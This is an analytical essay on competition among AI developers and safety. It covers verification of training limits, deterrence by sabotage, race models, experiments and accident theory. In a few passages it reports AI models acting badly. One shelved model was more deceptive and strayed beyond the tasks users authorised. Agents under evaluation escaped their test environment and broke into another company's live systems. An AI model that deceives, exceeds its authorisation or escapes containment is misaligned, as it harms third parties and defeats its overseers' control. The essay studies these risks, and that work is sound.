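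Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than its essays. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even have made dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Six weeks later Amodei proposed much stricter rules and wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports that position, but thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as copy its precautions.

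### Could governments verify each other's training?

An American law would not bind China, and neither government would accept a limit without some way to detect cheating. Most proposals for detecting cheating start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI training chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days. A site of that size uses as much electricity as a small city and is hard to hide.

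Inspectors who have found a data center still need a way to check what its chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the run to check whether the recorded training produces the saved weights.

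They would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips has worked on a forbidden run and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a developer secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, so that *f* is 0.01. Checking 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of catching it. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, because they can't sample one they don't know about. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes them easier to list, but chips can still go missing. In December members of Congress questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about.

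The limit would also need frequent revision. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power. Automated research would probably speed this up.

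Inspectors might also count every chip correctly and still miss an AI model that was secretly designing its successor. Amodei's waiting period depends on details like this, so to verify it, countries would need something like evaluators embedded in each other's laboratories.

A coordinated slowdown might require governments to be very intrusive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists capabilities that policymakers would need for a sudden one, including tracking important AI researchers, monitoring their computers, and making AI models refuse to help with research that speeds up AI. Democracies would find some of these measures hard to accept even if they worked, and China would be very unlikely to let American inspectors carry them out.

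### What Washington and Beijing have offered

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The plan fits China's wish for a larger role in setting international rules, but it is not an offer to limit its own frontier research.

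The two governments later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, during a state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay. The hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it lets each government learn about accidents that it would also want to avoid.

Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles. Those caps worked partly because satellites could count missile silos, but satellite images can't show how fast AI is improving itself.

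He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China during the talks. The controls could slow China's progress and give Washington something to trade. But China may distrust such an offer, just as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute, makes a related objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. It argues that the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved. Such a body would take longer to set up, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the current American government would refuse to join it.

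### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

If states can't agree on a penalty, each might threaten to impose one itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance over it. A state that saw a rival trying could spy on the project, sabotage it with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. This threat should deter rivals from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

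*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make deterrence more stable by explaining which actions would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities. It also suggests that inspections could reassure each side before it resorted to force. The paper argues that a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence would be a mistake, because China would notice it and respond.

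Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI version, a state has to strike first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve. It has a reason to act early, because it could lose its chance by waiting. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that spies may count chips and data centres but miss an important improvement in method. A state might then attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

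Defenders can answer that nuclear states have also lived with unclear red lines, and that even an uncertain risk of sabotage could make a government more cautious. But sabotage would be a clumsy way to enforce a slowdown. Companies use the same data centres for research and for serving ordinary customers, so an attack could disrupt both, and a developer with copies of its model elsewhere could start again within months. An ordinary failure in a large training run could also look like the start of an attack, so the new hotline may be useful for clearing up such confusion as well as for reporting accidents.

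## Does competition make developers less careful?

The games and models of racing described so far mostly assume that a developer in a hurry neglects its precautions. They don't show how much it neglects them, or whether real developers do so at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out how much, and many later models of AI races build on it.

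### How a small lead makes the leader careless

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

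In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1, equally bad.

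Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth it as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

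which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The second team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would also be just under 0.3. It can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could expect almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by staying behind, so it would overtake and the leader would lose.

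In this model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team without rivals would always choose complete safety. Competition is therefore the only thing in the model that can make a team careless. The model is useful for working out when competitive pressure is greatest, but not for finding out whether competition is what makes real developers careless. NASA, for instance, was careless in launching Challenger even though it had little competition.

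More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the second-best team tends to be closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is then μ/(n + 1). If μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Information can also increase the danger. The table uses the model's formulas for a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

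| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals might already be ahead, in which case cutting precautions would only make its win more dangerous. With two teams, that possibility is enough to keep both completely safe. A team that knows it has a close rival knows it must cut precautions to stay ahead. However, if capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many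 others.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms find it easier to pace themselves when they can see each other's progress, because they can respond when a rival speeds up. The teams here choose their precautions once, so seeing that a rival is close only adds pressure. Frontier developers are probably between these two cases, since they can compare released models every month but seldom see how carefully a rival tested its models.

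Because the leader's safety depends on enmity as well as on its lead, one remedy is to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If enmity is 1, firms promise half of these profits, and they value the donated money as much as their own profits, the effective enmity is halved. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

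### Will customers pay for safety?

Companies in many industries gain by being first to market, but most don't sell dangerously untested products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, attributes this to three outside pressures. Customers avoid products they know are unsafe, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators keep bad products off the market. Companies also want to protect their reputations, and many of their employees don't want to hurt anyone. The paper's example is the drug industry, where companies rarely race to the bottom.

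They expect customers, regulators and courts to put less pressure on AI developers to be careful than on other companies. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and its developer may not understand it much better, so an overconfident company could neglect precautions without realising it. Regulators also struggle to inspect these models, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules. If a disaster would cost more than a company could pay, the threat of a lawsuit can't make it take the full cost into account. A sudden leap in capability might also give a company such a large advantage that it no longer needed to worry about customers or courts.

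Even so, competition could make developers more careful in some respects. If a bank's AI agent deletes records or ignores instructions, the bank can switch to a competitor's, so developers have to compete on reliability as well as speed. An unreliable agent can harm a business more than an unreliable chatbot can, so this pressure should grow as agents take on more work.

But customers pay mainly for their own safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which can kill a pedestrian as well as the driver, so a driver who insists on good brakes also protects pedestrians. Some AI harms, however, fall mostly on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, mentions systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, which harm the people shown while giving the customer what he wanted. Customers also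 gain little from a filter that stops other people from designing biological weapons, and they may resent it if it blocks their own harmless questions. Competition could therefore make a company more careful about reliability but less careful about public dangers.

Speed may also be worth less than people assume. Latecomers can copy the leader, as DeepSeek did, and Askell and colleagues note that in some markets this is worth more than being first. They also cite research on races without a finish line, which suggests that a leader far ahead has little reason to trade safety for speed. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result and suggests the danger is greatest when the leading developers are close together, as they are now.

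### When would regulation help?

If competition does make developers too careless, whether regulation would help depends on the size of the risk, according to *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's model, developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. A careful developer works at speed 1, while a careless one works at a higher speed s but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything.

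Take a short race, in which the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they finish s times sooner and keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being careful if 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

This doesn't mean they will be careful. Imagine that half of a developer's opponents are careful and half are careless. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a careless one, which is three times as much before counting speed and risk. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

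p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be careful without any regulation. When it is between 33% and 78%, they end up careless although they would all be better off being careful, so regulation can help. Below 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk, so forcing them to be careful would make them worse off. With more than two competitors, regulation is useful over a wider range of risks, because it is more likely that at least one developer will be careless and win.

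The thresholds also depend on how much precautions slow a developer down. If carelessness makes a developer only 1.1 times as fast, both thresholds fall. Developers would then be better off being careful at any risk above about 9%, but competition would still keep them careless until the risk reached about 70%. So even precautions that slow developers only slightly may need enforcement.

Han and colleagues find that in very long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, developers may instead be too cautious when the risk is small. Heavy monitoring would make this worse.

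However, Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster may be acceptable to two companies that split a huge prize, but not to bystanders who could be hurt without getting any of it. If the measure included harm to bystanders, regulation would be justified at much lower risks. Han and colleagues are right that regulation can go too far, but their 33% threshold is far too high for a technology that could harm millions of bystanders.

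### What people do in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each participant ran a company competing against one other, and in every round both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or each company got 50 if they tied.

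At the end of the race, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. Only the winner faced this risk, and a setback meant losing all their earnings from the race.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly recorded two main predictions. They expected participants to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a separate test of each person's willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, and willingness to gamble made no significant difference. (They added the 10% group later.)

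The rules may partly explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a participant whose opponent always plays safe can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice. The chance of a setback is then only one-ninth of the maximum, which is 10% in the highest-risk group and about 7% in the middle group. Even in the highest-risk group, that participant could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both companies always played safe, so the first unsafe choice was tempting in both groups. But if both companies always chose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 90%, each could expect only about 7 units.

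Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. These exploratory results are weaker evidence, because researchers who search through data after their predictions fail are more likely to find something by chance. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. For someone who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. People who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

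The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just played safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development next, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, those ahead were if anything slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

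A larger problem is that every participant had a rival, so the researchers had no group working alone for comparison. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so people working alone might have made them too. And participants risked only their own money. The experiment provides some evidence about how competitors react to each other, but it doesn't establish that competition made them careless.

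### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with AI language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had made unsafe choices 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to that at 54%, while its GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

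The models also reacted to different things. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. In races with three to five companies, it made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described its executive as a risk-taker, it made unsafe choices more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models, unlike in the theories of Armstrong and Han.

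Some models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently. We therefore can't treat the results as a ranking of how careful AI models are. But they illustrate that the same payoffs can produce very different behaviour, which weakens any argument that infers a company's conduct from its incentives alone.

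### Have frontier developers cut their precautions?

The most specific report of a cut in safety testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave testers from months to days (Chivers 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but testers had only days for o3, a newer and more capable model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

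Many outlets carried the story, but all relied on the Financial Times. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper's evidence came from eight people familiar with the matter. Eight sources are a good basis for a news story, though people who are unhappy with a company are more likely to talk to reporters. OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

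Automation could explain the shorter testing time, but the report also described tests that OpenAI had not carried out. The company had committed to training special versions of its models to see how dangerous they could be if misused, for instance to make biological weapons. According to The Decoder, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model instead of the one the public would use. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

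*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety evaluations that came only after a model's release, too late to serve as an early warning. It also mentions that OpenAI disbanded the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI rushed its testing of an earlier model.

A few days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In its announcement, OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also said its safeguards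 would remain more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

This clause is close to a written version of the race to the bottom. The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition even if its own model was quite dangerous, and a third company could then make the same argument. Still, the clause only describes what OpenAI might do, and the requirement to announce any change would at least let outsiders object.

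Anthropic's policy changed further. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor describes the new policy as replacing an all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses.

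In its announcement, Anthropic gave much the same reason as Jared Kaplan, warning that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had once hoped for. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version.

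The new policy also added regular risk reports and a process for outside reviewers. Anthropic gave up a firm promise but agreed to disclose more of its work. Whether it became less careful depends on whether it would have kept the promise. A pledge offers little protection if a company will abandon it when keeping it would hurt the business, though abandoning a public pledge is embarrassing.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence against the claim that competition makes developers less careful. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users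 had authorised. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI held back a finished product even though Anthropic was a close competitor, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions unless enmity is also very low. Perhaps rivalry matters less than the model assumes, or perhaps other pressures had become stronger. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and the heads of the leading companies had just publicly said that AI development should slow down. A second embarrassing failure could have been very damaging.

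The decision also fits the argument about customers. People who use an AI agent don't want it to deceive them or go beyond its instructions, so OpenAI might have lost business by selling the model. We would learn more if a developer shelved a popular and reliable model only because it put outsiders at risk. The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

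### Was rivalry the cause?

Even when a company has clearly cut a precaution, there are possible explanations other than rivalry, and each predicts different things. Its managers might have become too optimistic after several harmless releases, they might be too new to the problem to know which tests matter, or they might have found a quicker way to do the same work.

| Why testing became shorter | What we would expect to see |
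|---|---|
| Rivalry | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to release a model, and recovers when the company's lead grows |
| Optimism | Testing shrinks after harmless releases, whatever rivals do |
| Inexperience | Testers miss whole types of danger, and improve after a failure |
| Efficiency | Testing takes less time but finds as many faults |

Several of these explanations could account for OpenAI's shorter testing. The company was well ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By April 2025 its lead had shrunk to a few months, so Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict fewer precautions. But OpenAI had also automated some of its tests by then, and it had released several models without a catastrophe, which could have made its managers optimistic. Two dates are not enough to separate these causes. The employees who blamed competition may well have been right, since they saw the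 decisions being made, but testers don't always know why managers set a deadline.

For Anthropic, we have the company's own explanation, which deserves some weight because companies rarely admit that competition led them to lower a standard. But blaming rivals also sounds better than admitting to wanting revenue, so a company may give that reason even when others mattered more. Messages managers wrote at the time of the decision would be better evidence than a public statement made afterwards.

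A rival's surprise release would make a useful natural experiment. Suppose a company had planned six weeks of tests but finished in two after a competitor unexpectedly released a better model. If it dropped tests it had considered necessary, and nothing else had changed, rivalry would be the likely cause. If several companies did the same after surprise releases, and tested for longer when they were well ahead, there would be strong evidence that competition makes developers less careful. Researchers would need to know each company's original plan, the tests it completed, the faults it found and its reason for stopping.

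Few outsiders have such records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well safety practices work in the real world. There are no standardised outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and little is known about how far they keep their voluntary commitments or what stops them. One study of earlier commitments found that companies kept some much better than others. The 2026 report says that competition intensifies the trade-off between speed and safety, but says more cautiously that firms which invest heavily in safety "may face competitive disadvantages".

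Experts are more confident than this evidence alone would justify. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The specialists put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if companies and governments continued their existing practices. With practical safeguards, they still rated five risks above 10%, but competition was no longer one of them. These estimates are informed opinions, and many of the specialists had presumably read the same models and news reports, so the survey adds little independent evidence about what companies do.

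*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. So far, the case that rivalry weakens precautions rests mostly on economic reasoning, the testimony of some employees and the companies' own explanations. Together, these make it likely that rivalry has shortened some tests and weakened some promises, especially where the precautions protect people outside the company, but they don't establish how large the effect is. Frontier developers must hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could start to measure the effect by recording how long each company planned to test a model and how long it actually tested it.

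## How can carelessness without ill intent cause serious damage?

Rivalry is only one reason a developer might leave out a precaution, and leaving one out often does no harm. Serious damage doesn't require anyone to intend it, but a fault has to get through and stay unnoticed until some ordinary event sets it off, and the harm then has to spread before anyone can stop it.

Suppose the hypothetical agent described earlier, which maintains hospital computers, sometimes restarts machines that are in use, but only when they have just installed an update. The manager releases it without the test that would have revealed the problem, and for months nothing happens. Then the maker of the hospitals' heart monitors sends out a routine update, and the agent shuts the monitors down. A technician who made the same mistake would have affected one ward, but copies of the agent work in 400 hospitals, and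 the update reaches all of them on the same night.

### What AI adds at each step

An engineer can write down what a pump should do and test whether it does it, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose agent, because customers will give it tasks that its developer never imagined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that designers often assume a narrower range of behaviour than a system is capable of. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that one part of the 737 MAX's flight controls had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed. A model that has behaved well as a chatbot may likewise behave differently once it can run commands on a customer's computers.

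Rare faults can survive thorough testing. If an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks, a tester who tries 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need to try about three million. Customers of a popular agent might run that many in a day, so they could well encounter the fault before testers do. For faults this rare, limiting what the agent may do and monitoring what it is doing help more than testing it longer before release.

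Harm can spread widely because developers supply the same model to many customers. Ordinary software already has this weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Kroll and colleagues recount that the crashes disrupted transport networks and financial markets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that institutions relying on shared AI models may likewise fail together.

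People may also have too little time to step in. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes crashes in which a car's autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. More time doesn't always help, because people tend to trust the machine. One testing company used voice-recognition software to look for cheating in English tests taken by immigrants to Britain. The software flagged an absurd 97% of the recordings, yet the company's reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid.

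All this can happen before a model goes on sale. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents were still under evaluation when they combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and break into another company's live systems. A developer that plans to have its precautions ready by release day may therefore be too late.

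### How rare mistakes add up

Suppose that a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and that one task in a million includes a harmful action. That makes 10 harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year. If checks catch a fraction *c* of them, the number that get through each year is

3,650 × (1 − c).

Most of these would be minor, such as a lost file or a wrong order. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one in a thousand is grave, such as a death.

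| Harmful actions caught | Uncaught harms per year | Average time between grave harms |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 37 | 27 years |
| 90% | 365 | 2.7 years |
| None | 3,650 | 100 days |

When the share of harms prevented falls from 99% to 90%, ten times as many get through, even if nobody intends any of them.

People could not do all this checking themselves. If each task took a minute to review, 10 million tasks would take almost 21,000 people an eight-hour day. Companies therefore have to rely largely on automatic checks, which may themselves use AI. If two checks each catch 90% of harms and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 99%, letting about 37 harms a year through. But if the second check can't detect half of what the first one misses, perhaps because the same model does both, about 200 a year would get through.

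If the mistakes were unrelated, 37 a year would average one every ten days, and the developer could learn from the first few. If they all came from one condition, like the monitor update, all 37 could happen in a single night.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

A developer that sees a few small failures has a chance to fix their cause, but it may instead get used to them, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster.

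Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, and neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned one, and the damage recurred on later flights. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, both organisations responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette". On a flight in April 1985, a main seal failed completely and lost almost twice as much rubber as the engineers had calculated was possible. A NASA manager then formally barred launches because of the problem, but waived that restriction six times in a row.

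Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last launch. That record seemed reassuring, but even if every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The space shuttle Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986, when the temperature was forecast to be below freezing. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far, but they could not prove that cold had caused the seal damage on earlier flights. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, and nobody compared them with the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers,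 and seven astronauts died.

After a long study of NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that all but one of the contractor's engineers expected further damage rather than a catastrophe. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) rejects the common view that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Over the years, engineers and managers had explained each burnt seal as a separate, local problem, fixed it, and accepted a little more damage than before. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

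NASA was also under financial pressure, because it had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often. The pattern was hard for senior officials to notice, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on what each team told them.

People can follow all of their organisation's rules and still take less care than the danger requires. Six months before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Since someone inside the company had foreseen the harm, "negligence" seems a fair word for what the two organisations did, even if no single person at the final meeting deserves most of the blame. Vaughan, by contrast, describes the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct, and Barkett and colleagues say that organisations can drift towards failure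 without negligence.

Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies may be drifting in a similar way. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company concludes that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. This reasoning is worse than NASA's in one respect, because the shuttle kept flying with much the same joint, while an AI company replaces its models every few months, so an old model's safety record is weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

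The comparison is weak in other respects. Engineers could measure a burnt O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Deviance requires an agreed standard, and AI developers are still writing theirs. They also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did, and the largest ones employ substantial safety teams.

Barkett and colleagues admit that the evidence so far would also fit companies that are learning as they go. They suggest checking whether a company changes its safety policy in response to new safety findings, which would point to learning, or to moves by competitors, which would point to drift. By that test, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks like drift, because the company cited its competitors. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results looks like learning. Two decisions are too few to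 show which is more common.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, and contradictory instrument readings led the operators to misunderstand what was happening inside the reactor. When a dam breaks, by contrast, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they can understand what went wrong.

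Critch and Krueger note that Perrow attributed the loss of Challenger, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the nuclear disaster at Chernobyl to serious failures of management. Although he is the best-known theorist of unavoidable, or "normal", accidents, he did not count Challenger as one, and he thought that people could have avoided some of the worst accidents.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its designers have aims besides safety. Agents that pass work to each other seem to fit this description well. Reorganising them doesn't easily remove the danger. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that centralising a system makes it less complex but couples its parts more tightly, while decentralising it does the reverse.

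But Perrow was mainly explaining how small failures combine, and an AI model can cause damage through a single failure, such as a wrong answer that somebody acts on. Tight coupling is also more of a choice in AI than in a nuclear reactor, where physics determines how fast events unfold. A developer can make an agent ask before it deletes anything, or send an update to a few customers before the rest. A developer that skips such precautions to save time can't fairly call the resulting accident inevitable.

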